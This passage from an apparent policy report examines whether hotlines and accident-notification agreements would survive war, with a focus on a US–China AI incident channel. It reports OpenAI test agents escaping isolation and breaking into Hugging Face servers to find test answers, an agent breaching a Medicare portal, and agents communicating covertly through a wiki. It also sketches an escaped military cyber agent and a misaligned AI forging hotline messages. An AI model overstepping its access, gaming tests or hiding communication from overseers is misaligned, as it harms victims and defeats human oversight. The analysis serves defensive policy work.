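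Keeping the treaty did come to look like weakness. During the three wars, India was showing its resolve with its army, and few people treated the treaty as a measure of that resolve. This had changed by September 2016, when militants attacked an Indian army base at Uri. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told officials that blood and water could not flow together, and India temporarily suspended the commissioners' meetings. After Pahalgam, the government wanted to act immediately, before it had decided on or prepared a military strike, and the treaty was among the most valuable things it could withhold from Pakistan.

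This is the best single explanation, but it has two problems. It is easy to explain any abandoned commitment by saying that keeping it had come to look weak. India also had older grievances and had formally asked to renegotiate the treaty in January 2023 and August 2024, so the Pahalgam attack may have been more an opportunity to act than the reason for acting.

The fear of looking weak also doesn't explain why India suspended the water treaty but kept exchanging lists of nuclear sites with Pakistan. India probably treated the two agreements differently because Pakistan can't retaliate in kind over water. If India abandoned the nuclear agreement, its own reactors would lose the same protection as Pakistan's, but Pakistan is downstream and can't cut off India's water. In repeated-game terms, India gained very little from mutual restraint over the rivers, so the threat of losing it deterred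 little.

The case therefore suggests two changes to the survival conditions. The question about detecting a breach has to include whether the injured side could do anything about it. The question about weakness has to cover the crisis before a war as well as the war itself, because a government that isn't yet fighting may look for something to cancel. It would be more likely to choose a joint AI research programme or an exchange of inspectors than a private restraint on each side's own conduct, since cancelling the restraint wouldn't visibly punish anyone.

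India's suspension of the treaty stopped much of the cooperation over the rivers, though the water kept flowing. According to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of the Press Briefing by the Spokesperson* (2025), the flow of the Chenab, one of the western rivers, varied abruptly for about a week in December 2025. Pakistan inferred that India had released water without giving notice or sharing data. Pakistan's commissioner wrote to his Indian counterpart for an explanation, as the treaty provides, so Pakistan was still following the treaty while India held it in abeyance.

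### Predictions and outcomes

The predictions below apply the survival conditions as they stood before the Indus case suggested any changes.

| Agreement | Conflict | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indus Waters Treaty | 1965, 1971 and 1999 | River shares hold; joint work stops | The treaty outlasted all three wars, including its joint commission |
| Indus Waters Treaty | 2025 | River shares hold; joint work stops once fighting starts | India suspended the whole treaty two weeks before the fighting |
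| Ban on attacking nuclear sites | 1999 | Holds | No confirmed attack; lists continued |
| Ban on attacking nuclear sites | May 2025 | Holds | No confirmed attack; lists exchanged in January 2026 |
| Military operations line | 1999 | Keeps working | The two officers arranged the withdrawal |
| Military operations line | May 2025 | Keeps working | An early approach failed; a later call carried the ceasefire |
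| Missile-test notification | May 2025 | Probably continues | Unclear |
| Nuclear-accident notification | May 2025 | Doubtful, because it means admitting a failure | Untested; possibly expired |
| Hotlines | March 2022 accident, in peacetime | Used | Reportedly not used |

The test does well on the nuclear ban and the military line, but badly on the Indus treaty. It underestimated how well the joint work would hold up in three wars and overestimated how well the river shares would hold up in 2025. Even the successes are weak evidence, because hindsight influenced both the predictions and the choice of cases. The many talks and exchanges that India and Pakistan let lapse have been studied less than the agreements that lasted.

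These conflicts also all involve the same two states, neither of which had nuclear weapons in 1965 or 1971. Open war lasted about two weeks in 1971, and the fighting in 2025 lasted four days. A restraint that holds for four days might not hold for a year, when supplies run low and one side is losing. Outsiders also helped. The World Bank backed the river treaty, and the United States pressed for an end to the fighting in 1999 and 2025. No outside power would have as much influence over a war between the United States and China.

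None of these conflicts was a general war, so they offer almost no evidence on whether a commitment's equipment and staff would survive one.

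## Crisis hotlines between warring governments

A hotline works only if every machine and person along it does, and a government that would rather not talk can interrupt it at almost any point. Most of the publicly known failures of the lines between Washington, Moscow and Beijing were due to silence or refusal, and only a few to broken equipment. India's silence after its stray missile in 2022 fits this pattern.

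### From sender to decision-maker

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the first hotline in August 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how slowly their leaders could reach each other. During the crisis, Soviet diplomats in Washington handed their telegrams to a messenger and hoped he would go straight to the Western Union office. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, broadcast one reply over Radio Moscow because it was quicker.

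On the Moscow line, a leader approves a draft message, which operators encrypt and send as text in the sender's own language. Operators at the other end decrypt and acknowledge it, and translators work from the written words. Text is slower than a telephone call, but live interpreting is more prone to error, and two angry leaders talking directly could make things worse.

Encryption also proved who was calling. The original line used one-time tapes, long random keys that the operators used once and threw away. A message that decrypted properly must have come from someone with the matching tape. Each government delivered tapes to the other's capital through its embassy. Enemies usually close each other's embassies when a war starts, so the line would have stopped working once the tapes ran out. Any modern line that needs fresh keys has the same weakness unless both sides store enough of them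 beforehand.

The last step, getting the message to someone with the authority to reply, is the hardest to engineer because somebody has to decide whom to wake. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first hotline message of the Six-Day War in June 1967, the American terminal was in the Pentagon, and staff had to connect it to the White House.

Less is known about the Chinese end. In Mishra's *China* (2024), an interview with Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Zhao says that a telecommunications directorate in the leadership compound at Zhongnanhai reportedly receives messages even on the defence lines and decides which military office should get them. An American defence secretary would therefore have to go through the political leadership's switchboard before reaching any Chinese officer. On a line for satellite collisions, by contrast, the US military's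 space operations centre sends warnings directly to its Chinese counterparts, without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy.

### Preventing, limiting and ending a war

Nearly all the evidence on hotlines is about preventing wars. The best-documented case is the Six-Day War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides but did not fight each other. All the hotline messages from that war are now public, and 85.7 percent of them were attempts to manage the crisis. Another 4.8 percent were threats or escalation, and 9.5 percent were mixed or unclear. These percentages would be consistent with a total of 21 messages, in which case only one was a threat or escalation.

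The count measures what the senders intended, which may differ from what they achieved. On 10 June 1967 Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action. The Australian defence scholar Desmond Ball thought the exchange that followed might have prevented a confrontation between the superpowers. Steven Miller, in a 2021 study of nuclear hotlines, concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment. Both were interpreting the same messages, and no one can know what would have happened without the hotline.

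The rest of the record is thin. There is no known use of the line during Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials feared was cover for a real attack. In December 1984 the Soviet Union reportedly used it to explain that a missile heading towards Hamburg was a mistake, but the story seems to have originated in a British tabloid. Neither government has published a full list of uses, so the best and worst cases may still be secret. There is no good evidence on whether hotlines have changed the outcome of a crisis.

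**Limiting a war** is a separate use for a hotline, after fighting has begun. With a working line, enemies could agree on limits that nobody would guess, such as a two-day pause or a particular strip of sea, instead of relying on Schelling's conspicuous ones. Even a line that rarely helped could save many lives. Suppose a limited nuclear war would kill a million people, an all-out one would kill a billion, and one in five limited wars would escalate. A line that stopped one escalation in a thousand would save about 200,000 lives for each limited nuclear war, on average. But nuclear powers have never tested a hotline this way in a nuclear war, and the estimate counts lives saved from nuclear weapons, not from misaligned AI.

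To end a war, governments need a hotline that still works after the worst of the fighting. Ball pointed out in 1991 that the Moscow hotline was not designed to work during a war. Its terminals were close to the targets that a nuclear attack would hit first, so leaders might lose it around the time when most of the deaths could still be prevented. The technical details are secret and his assessment is old, but no government has publicly shown that its hotlines would do better.

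### Calls that Beijing did not take

China's record matters most for an AI hotline because China would be at one end of it. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over Zhenbao Island, on the river border between the two nuclear-armed countries. Days later Soviet Premier Kosygin tried to telephone the Chinese leadership, and the Chinese operator reportedly called him a revisionist and refused to put him through. The operator's words come from later accounts and may be embellished, but Beijing also told Moscow to use diplomatic channels instead, so the refusal looks deliberate. This is the closest precedent for a hotline call between nuclear powers whose troops are fighting each other.

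The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their presidents in the late 1990s and added a defence hotline in 2008. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where China held the crew. American officials tried repeatedly to reach Chinese leaders and got no answer. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said it was sometimes "hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone" in very difficult moments.

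The same thing happened in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Mishra cites reports that the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the crisis line and that Wei did not take the call. China's defence ministry later said it had declined the call because the shooting had spoiled the atmosphere for one, which rules out faulty equipment or an inattentive duty officer as the cause.

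China also suspended a hotline with Taiwan in 2016, after Taiwanese voters chose a president who did not favour closer ties. China had set up the line in 2015, under a Taiwanese president who did. It suspended the line before any fighting, as India did with the Indus treaty.

Chinese officers do sometimes answer American calls. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart and assured him that the United States was not about to attack. Those calls offered reassurance that China wanted, whereas in 2001 and 2023 Beijing considered itself the injured party. Zhao also attributes China's reluctance over crisis rules to a broader disagreement with Western governments about which military behaviour is risky. Beijing may see a hotline as a way for the United States to continue, at less risk, behaviour that China objects to.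 This evidence doesn't settle how Chinese leaders would act in a war, but it would be rash to assume that China would answer a hotline call.

### Why enemies avoid talking

Mastro's *The Costs of Conversation* (2019) offers the best-developed explanation of why governments at war refuse to talk. She argues that before a government agrees to direct talks, it considers whether the enemy would take its openness for weakness and what the enemy could then do about it. If the enemy could escalate in the hope of forcing a collapse, even agreeing to meet is dangerous. A government therefore waits until it has shown that it can endure the fighting and until the enemy has little capacity left to intensify it.

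Her four main cases come from three Asian wars. China rejected ceasefire proposals during the first winter of its intervention in Korea, then entered talks in July 1951, when the front had settled near the 38th parallel. North Vietnam refused direct talks through years of American bombing. It accepted them in April 1968, after the Tet Offensive had demonstrated its strength and President Lyndon Johnson had restricted the bombing. The other two cases are the opposing sides of the 1962 war between China and India. China, which was winning, proposed talks within days, but India would not negotiate unless China first pulled back.

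The 1962 pair is the most persuasive because it compares the two sides of the same war. But there are only four cases, and some of them also fit another theory, that governments start talking once they can tell from the fighting roughly how the war will end. The cases also concern peace talks, whereas a message about a runaway AI system would contain no offer of peace and so might avoid the problem.

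A technical line would probably avoid only part of this problem. Austin's call in 2023 carried no peace offer either, and China still refused it. In that case, and apparently in 1969, simply taking the call would have been a concession. A technical line would have to make receiving a message so routine that it no longer counted as a decision. The satellite line suggests that this is possible in peacetime, because specialists handle the warnings and no minister has to agree to a conversation.

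The danger of exploitation could be worse for an AI hotline than for peace talks. Suppose an American model has escaped and is disrupting the US military's supply networks. If the United States warned China, China would learn that those networks were in trouble, possibly when an attack would do the most damage. China would want to read such a message for its intelligence value, but the United States would have a reason not to send it. A technical line therefore makes the receiver less likely to refuse messages, but it does much less to reassure the sender.

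### The US–China AI incident channel

At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents that reach the level of national security. They had discussed a way to do this before their leaders met, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). They made no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), so the public commitment consists of two parallel statements.

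The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements and shows that China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese one.

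The disagreement over names is probably cosmetic. The White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's more careful reply that it "respects the US side's wording". Someone will still have to define what the channel covers, and an "SI incident" could be a narrower category than an "AI incident".

The choice of officials matters more. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the dialogue comes under the two countries' trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it and have already held a first session. Both have direct access to their presidents, which helps in peacetime, but neither commands any forces, and a war over Taiwan would stop trade talks at once. If the same offices run the incident channel, it could close too.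 ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, and the channel might be safer there.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Earlier he had suggested that the talks could cover responses to one misalignment problem, uncontrollable AI agents, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

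Almost everything else about the channel is still undefined, including what would trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, an agent that had copied itself to foreign servers might go unreported until it caused serious harm. Triolo's would catch it earlier but could produce many more messages, and in wartime officials would have to distinguish these incidents from a great deal of deliberate hacking.

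The channel's staffing and procedure are also unclear. Triolo thought it would need dedicated technical staff, and that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Without such reporting, the staff might know less about an incident than the press. He also expected the channel to be useful in tense periods if it protected sensitive information. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, who said the open questions were how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end".

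Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The channel's details were still due for discussion on the second day, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026). Neither government appears to have published any triggers, staffing or operating procedure for it by the end of the month. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026) describes both sides gathering leverage for that meeting, with tariffs and chip controls among the disputes. So far the two governments have only promised to build the hotline, and its chances in a war depend on decisions they have not announced.

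### Design choices

The first choice is whether the line should connect leaders or technical staff. Leaders can order a ceasefire, but calls between them are political, and either side can refuse one as a protest. Engineers can exchange server addresses at any hour without anyone losing face. They can't promise that a missile unit will hold its fire, though, so they need a written rule about when to contact someone who can. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. For most AI incidents a technical desk seems the better choice, with a separate leaders' line for the few that could start or widen a war.

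A message can also go through a neutral state. China has often done this when it had no direct line. In the early 1970s it used Pakistan and Romania to reach Washington. Japan sent its surrender offer in August 1945 through Switzerland and Sweden. Switzerland reportedly passed messages between the United States and Iran in January 2020, within hours of the American killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Enemies find this route easier to accept because neither has to be seen talking to the other. But it is better as a backup than as the first choice, because the neutral government would learn about the accident and the message would take longer to arrive. An AI system could spread far through computer networks in a few hours.

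Routine test messages are easy to send and could make a hotline more reliable. The operators of the Moscow line have traditionally exchanged them every hour. Tests find faults and keep the staff in practice. They also make it harder for a government to go silent unnoticed, because it would have to stop the hourly messages, whereas it can ignore a ringing phone by doing nothing. Each test should require a reply from a person, since automatic acknowledgements could continue long after the staff had left.

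Backup links matter most in a general war. CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a secure system that several nuclear-armed states would share and that would keep working when ordinary networks failed. Its designers also have non-nuclear catastrophes in mind, so AI accidents would fit. The political obstacle is that the system is multilateral. Zhao told Mishra that China prefers private bilateral channels for serious messages and uses multilateral forums mainly for publicity, although he thought the institute's technical ideas worth discussing. The United States and China could build the same resilience into a line of their own. They should do it at the start, because hotlines are rarely upgraded. The Moscow line has had only three publicly known upgrades, in 1971, 1984 and 2008.

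A fragile line might discourage war, but this seems a weak reason to leave an AI line fragile. Leaders who doubt they could talk their way out of a nuclear war may be more careful about getting into one, and Schelling himself observed that good communications are not always an advantage. However, an AI accident might happen during a war that the fear of losing contact had already failed to prevent.

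Protection against forged messages is more important for an AI hotline than for older hotlines, because the forger could be the system the message is about. A misaligned AI with access to government networks might send a false all-clear, or a false warning that got its opponents disconnected. The keys that prove a sender's identity should therefore stay on separate hardware with no network connection, and two people should have to approve each message. Voice is a bad choice now that AI can imitate a president convincingly. Even perfect authentication proves only that the enemy's government sent the message, and that government may be lying.

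### How the hotline rates

The ratings below assume a direct line with routine tests. "Good" means the condition is unlikely to end the commitment, and "poor" means it probably would.

| Condition | Limited war | General war |
|---|---|---|
| Works without fresh cooperation | Poor for leaders, who must agree to each call; fair for a staffed technical desk | Poor |
| Forgoes little military advantage | Good | Good |
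| Reveals few targets or secrets | Good for the line itself; fair for what it carries | Fair, since the terminals may be near command centres |
| Breach is visible, and the injured side can respond | Fair: missed tests are obvious, but the only direct reply is more silence | Poor: silence could be bomb damage |
| Doesn't look weak | Poor for leaders; fair for technical staff | Uncertain |
| Equipment and staff survive | Good | Poor without hardened backups |

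The line would probably stay connected in a limited war, and the biggest obstacle would be getting the other side to answer. A leaders' line rates poor to fair on that record, and it would probably work best late in the war, when both governments wanted to end it. A technical desk rates fair, perhaps somewhat better if it had carried routine messages for years before the war.

In a general war, both are rated poor, and hardened equipment could raise the rating only a little because it would not protect the officials who have to answer. The low rating matters less for misalignment than for nuclear war, because a general war might also destroy many of the data centres that a dangerous AI system would need. In either kind of war, a hotline reduces misalignment risk only if one side uses it to send the other credible, actionable information about an AI system.

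## Emergency notification of AI accidents

A warning about an AI accident can fail before it reaches a hotline. The developer has to notice the problem, trace it to its own system, and tell its government. That government has to decide to warn the other state, whose officials have to believe the warning and act on it. Two accidents in 2026 show how slow the early steps can be, even in peacetime.

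### How long the early steps took in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computer systems, in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. Some of the agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led to the discovery, and the link to Hugging Face was established on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

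Hugging Face had already caught the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. The companies realized that OpenAI's agents were responsible only after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken some of the same credentials. Two states at war would find it very hard to trace an attack this way, because the victim and the culprit would have to compare evidence.

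OpenAI had missed earlier chances. Its monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July about agents misbehaving inside its research network. After the first alert, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the second, responders took a compromised server offline, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers who reviewed the incident to cover only 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the company's response.

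The other accident was reported more slowly. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach (84 counting from the American date, 18 June).

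| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| The agents break in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI notices the activity | 19 July | By 12 August, in a retrospective review |
| OpenAI links it to the victim | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The victim's staff start to deal with the message | 20 July | 11 September |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to send an email about it. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later during a daily check. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A direct line to an Australian government desk staffed around the clock could have saved most of those nine days, but it would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach and report it. Australia's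 own systems had also missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports, so Australia couldn't have reported it first.

A developer that knows about an accident may also decide to keep quiet. In September, Fortune (2026) described research into OpenAI agents that had been using a German wiki to communicate. Their activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, and the researchers inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. The evidence is circumstantial, but if the inference is right, OpenAI detected and contained the accident but apparently did not disclose it.

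People would probably notice an AI system causing obvious damage sooner than these delays suggest. OpenAI also found that the automatic review it uses for its public products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. But the company had left those safeguards out of its tests to measure what the models could do, and a military might leave them out of a cyber weapon for similar reasons. A government that operates its own military system doesn't depend on a company to report an accident, but secrecy could mean that the people who see the damage have never heard of the system causing it.

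### Triggers and content in the nuclear agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to warn each other about nuclear accidents. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that both governments feared that a malfunction, a human failure, an unauthorised act or a misread incident could start a nuclear war. Each had to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each also had to try to make its weapon harmless. Urgent messages were to go mainly over the Moscow hotline.

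The word "unexplained" would be very useful in an AI agreement because the duty to warn would begin before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI, by contrast, warned Hugging Face only after finding evidence of a connection. Another article of the 1971 agreement applies to the state that observes a problem. If its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects or signs of interference, and this could create a risk of war, it must notify the other side. Either government may also ask the other about an unexplained nuclear incident. An AI agreement could similarly let the victim of an incident ask the other side whether it was the source. The victim may learn of an attack first, as Hugging Face did several days before OpenAI.

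The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, is more detailed about content. The convention's text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a state to give notice when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* reports 136 parties, including several international organisations.

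The state must "forthwith" report the accident's nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures, and send updates as the emergency develops. The first warning can therefore be short and incomplete. Every party must also keep a contact point available at all times, which would have prevented OpenAI's email from going unread for 36 hours.

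In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Ruhl, a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, proposed an AI version of the 1971 agreement. In one of his examples, an American autonomous weapon loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military tells China that the weapon's actions are unintended.

A workable trigger could combine the two nuclear texts by requiring notification when an AI system is acting without authorisation, has reached or may reach computers in the other country, and could cause serious harm or look like an attack. The Medicare breach would meet the first two conditions but probably not the third. Of the two triggers experts suggested to VOA, Triolo's would cover the breach and Chan's would not. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a national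 security threshold for the US–China channel. Such a threshold leaves officials to decide whether an accident is serious enough to report while it is still unfolding.

### Whether states gave the nuclear warnings

Compliance with the 1971 agreement is hard to judge because most crisis communications are classified, as Ruhl notes. More is known about the 1986 convention, and part of its record is poor. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 in the air. No government has declared the release. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) compared the isotopes in air filters from before, during and after the release and found a pattern consistent with civilian nuclear activity. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western reports blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.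 The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which should have received a notification, had to ask the monitoring networks for their readings (*Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*).

The ruthenium concentrations over most of Europe were too low to endanger health, so the state responsible could have argued that the duty to notify never applied. A state could make the same argument under an AI agreement with a similar threshold, and there would be no equivalent of the radiation monitors that at least made the release public. *Another Russian Radiation Coverup*, by the radiation-monitoring group Safecast, describes the nuclear arrangements as operating "essentially on the honor system". Notification of AI accidents would depend even more on states' honesty, because an escaped system may leave few traces outside the networks it enters.

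The convention does not require states to give notice of accidents with nuclear weapons. In a declaration in the IAEA's records, Egypt mentioned that the five recognised nuclear powers had said they were ready to do so voluntarily. An AI agreement with the same exception for military systems would leave out many of the accidents that matter most in a war.

*Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (Novotná and Handrlica) concludes that, on paper, the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents still applies in wartime, even to accidents caused by a military attack. It finds it much less clear who has to give notice when one party occupies another's power plant, as Russia does at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. The same question could arise with AI if one country's model escaped from another country's servers, or if an enemy had stolen it. An agreement should therefore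 require any state that knows about the accident and has some control over the system to give notice, even if two states may then report the same event.

In one encouraging wartime case, Ukraine told the IAEA on 24 February 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion, that Russian forces had taken the Chernobyl plant (World Nuclear Association, *Ukraine*). So notification through an international body can work during an invasion. But Ukraine was reporting its enemy's actions, which is much easier than admitting to an accident of its own.

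### Why a government at war might stay silent

A state that warns an enemy about an AI accident admits that its armed forces have lost control of something. When an Indian missile strayed into Pakistan in 2022, India did not call Pakistan, although the two countries were at peace. A confidential message would be less embarrassing than a public one, but an enemy could publish it. The 1986 convention lets a state provide information in confidence, but this would offer little protection once the two sides were at war.

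A useful warning may also reveal a secret weapon. In August 2019, an explosion at Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, released radiation. The United States concluded that it came from an attempt to recover an experimental nuclear-powered missile from the seabed, according to the Atlantic Council's *With nuclear stakes, the world cannot afford Russian obfuscation*. Soon after the explosion, two Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped sending their readings to an international network. Russia quickly admitted the accident because there were witnesses and local news reports, but Safecast's *Honor among nuclear neighbors* says it never gave accurate information about the radiation. A government with a secret cyber weapon would probably also admit only what others could already see and withhold the details that would help them.

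A government could lie about AI accidents, either by inventing one to get the enemy's servers switched off or by ordering an attack and blaming a runaway AI system. Sisson, speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks, but the victim sees the same damage in either case. On the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. His company had worked with OpenAI and shared evidence with it. A Chinese general reading an American message during a war over Taiwan would have no such cooperation or shared evidence to rely on.

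Finally, the enemy could exploit the accident. A warning would reveal any trouble in the sender's networks and describe a method of attack that worked. The enemy could even capture a copy of the system and use it.

### Why it might send the warning anyway

A state at war would warn its enemy about an AI accident mainly because it fears retaliation for an attack that nobody ordered. The enemy will probably blame that state anyway, so silence offers little protection. Fear of retaliation is a weak motive if the AI system has broken into another military network, because both sides will be doing that deliberately. It is much stronger if the system has attacked something both sides had been sparing, such as mainland power grids.

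The other reason to warn an enemy is to get its help. OpenAI could shut down its own agents and rebuild its servers, but Hugging Face had to secure its own systems. In a war, the enemy may be the only one able to remove copies of an escaped system from computers on its territory. That gives a government a reason to warn the enemy only if it fears that the system could come back and harm its own side or start a wider war. If the system is hurting only the enemy, some commanders will see no reason to stop it.

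The warning can include some evidence of good faith. A government that wanted to disable an enemy's power grid would be unlikely to tell the enemy how to stop the attack. Disclosing the flaw that the AI system exploits is therefore a costly signal, meaning that a liar would lose more by sending it than an honest government would. The signal isn't conclusive, since a liar could disclose a minor flaw to protect a more useful one.

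The recipient doesn't have to be sure that the warning is true. Suppose *q* is the chance that it is genuine, *L* is the net benefit of acting on a genuine warning, and *C* is the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile if the expected benefit, qL, exceeds the expected cost, (1 − q)C, which gives

**q > C/(C + L).**

If closing a software flaw would do 1 unit of harm and prevent 50 in a real emergency, the recipient should do it whenever the chance that the warning is genuine exceeds about 2 percent. If the sender asks for an air-defence network to go offline, acting on a false warning might do 50 units of harm, and the recipient would need to be at least 50 percent confident. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a warning between enemies should ask for something that would do little harm if the warning were false. The recipient should also be able to check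 the request on its own computers, since a request to trust the sender would probably fail.

### A minimal warning

A warning can follow that advice without describing how the AI model works or where the sender keeps it. The first message might read:

> At 02:10 UTC on 14 March we found an AI system attacking computer networks. It has probably reached electricity networks in your country. We did not authorise these attacks and are trying to stop them. The system enters through the software flaw described below and leaves files with the fingerprints listed below. Please close the flaw and block the files. We are not asking you to disconnect any military system or to give us access to your networks. We do not know whether we have found every copy. We will write again by 08:10 UTC.

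A file's fingerprint is a short code that identifies the file without revealing its contents. The recipient can confirm the attack by searching its networks for matching files, but a match doesn't prove that the attack was accidental. Fingerprints stop matching if the AI system rewrites its files, so the flaw is the more important clue. The sender should also remove any network address that could lead the enemy to the sender's military servers.

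OpenAI's email to Services Australia is a modest precedent for such a message. It described the vulnerability and what the model had done, without explaining how the model worked. The agency's security staff confirmed the vulnerability five days later. But they probably had no reason to suspect a trick, and five days would be far too slow for a system that was still spreading.

The promise of an update matters because the sender's first account may be wrong. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible model family by 23 July, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July. If a government declared an accident over and then had to correct itself, an enemy that already suspected it of lying would take the correction as evidence.

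### An escaped cyber agent in a limited and a general war

Suppose the United States and China are fighting a limited war around Taiwan. An American military cyber agent built to disrupt the computers that schedule Chinese naval supplies escapes its operators' control. It starts attacking anything connected to those computers, and a port city on the Chinese mainland loses power. Neither side had attacked the other's civilian electricity supply before.

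American officials would have good reason to send the minimal warning, since China might take the blackout as the start of a campaign against its cities and respond in kind. The intelligence agency that found the software flaw would object to disclosing it, because the same flaw might give access to other Chinese networks. That objection would weaken once Chinese engineers had the agent on their own machines and could find the flaw. Delay is a bigger danger, because if the Americans took a week to recognise their own agent, as OpenAI did in July, China might retaliate before the warning was ready.

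If the warning arrived in time, Chinese technicians could check it within hours and would probably close the flaw, because doing so would help them even if the Americans were lying. That would help contain the agent, but it is much less certain that Chinese leaders would refrain from retaliating. They would have to believe that the attack was an accident, and even then they might retaliate to discourage carelessness.

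In a general war, the same message would have little chance of working. The line might be down, and the engineers who could use the information might be dead or busy restoring power to bombed cities. An attack on a power grid would no longer cross any limit, so the sender would have little added retaliation to fear and strong reason to let the damage continue. It would still want to warn China if the agent had reached China's nuclear early-warning system, because Chinese leaders might think that a nuclear strike was coming. The 1971 agreement addressed this danger by covering interference with warning systems. But a real nuclear strike might also begin by blinding those systems, so Chinese leaders would find this most important warning the hardest to believe.

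### How notification rates

The ratings assume that the two governments agreed on the minimal warning before the war and have a technical desk to send it to.

| Condition | Limited war | General war |
|---|---|---|
| Works without fresh cooperation | Fair: one side can send it alone, but the other has to read it and act | Poor |
| Forgoes little military advantage | Fair: it gives up a method of attack, often one the enemy would soon find | Poor |
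| Reveals few targets or secrets | Fair for the minimal warning; poor for the detail that the 1986 convention requires | Poor |
| Breach is visible, and the injured side can respond | Poor: silence looks the same as ignorance | Poor |
| Doesn't look weak | Poor if leaders send it; fair between technical staff | Uncertain |
| Equipment and staff survive | Good | Poor |

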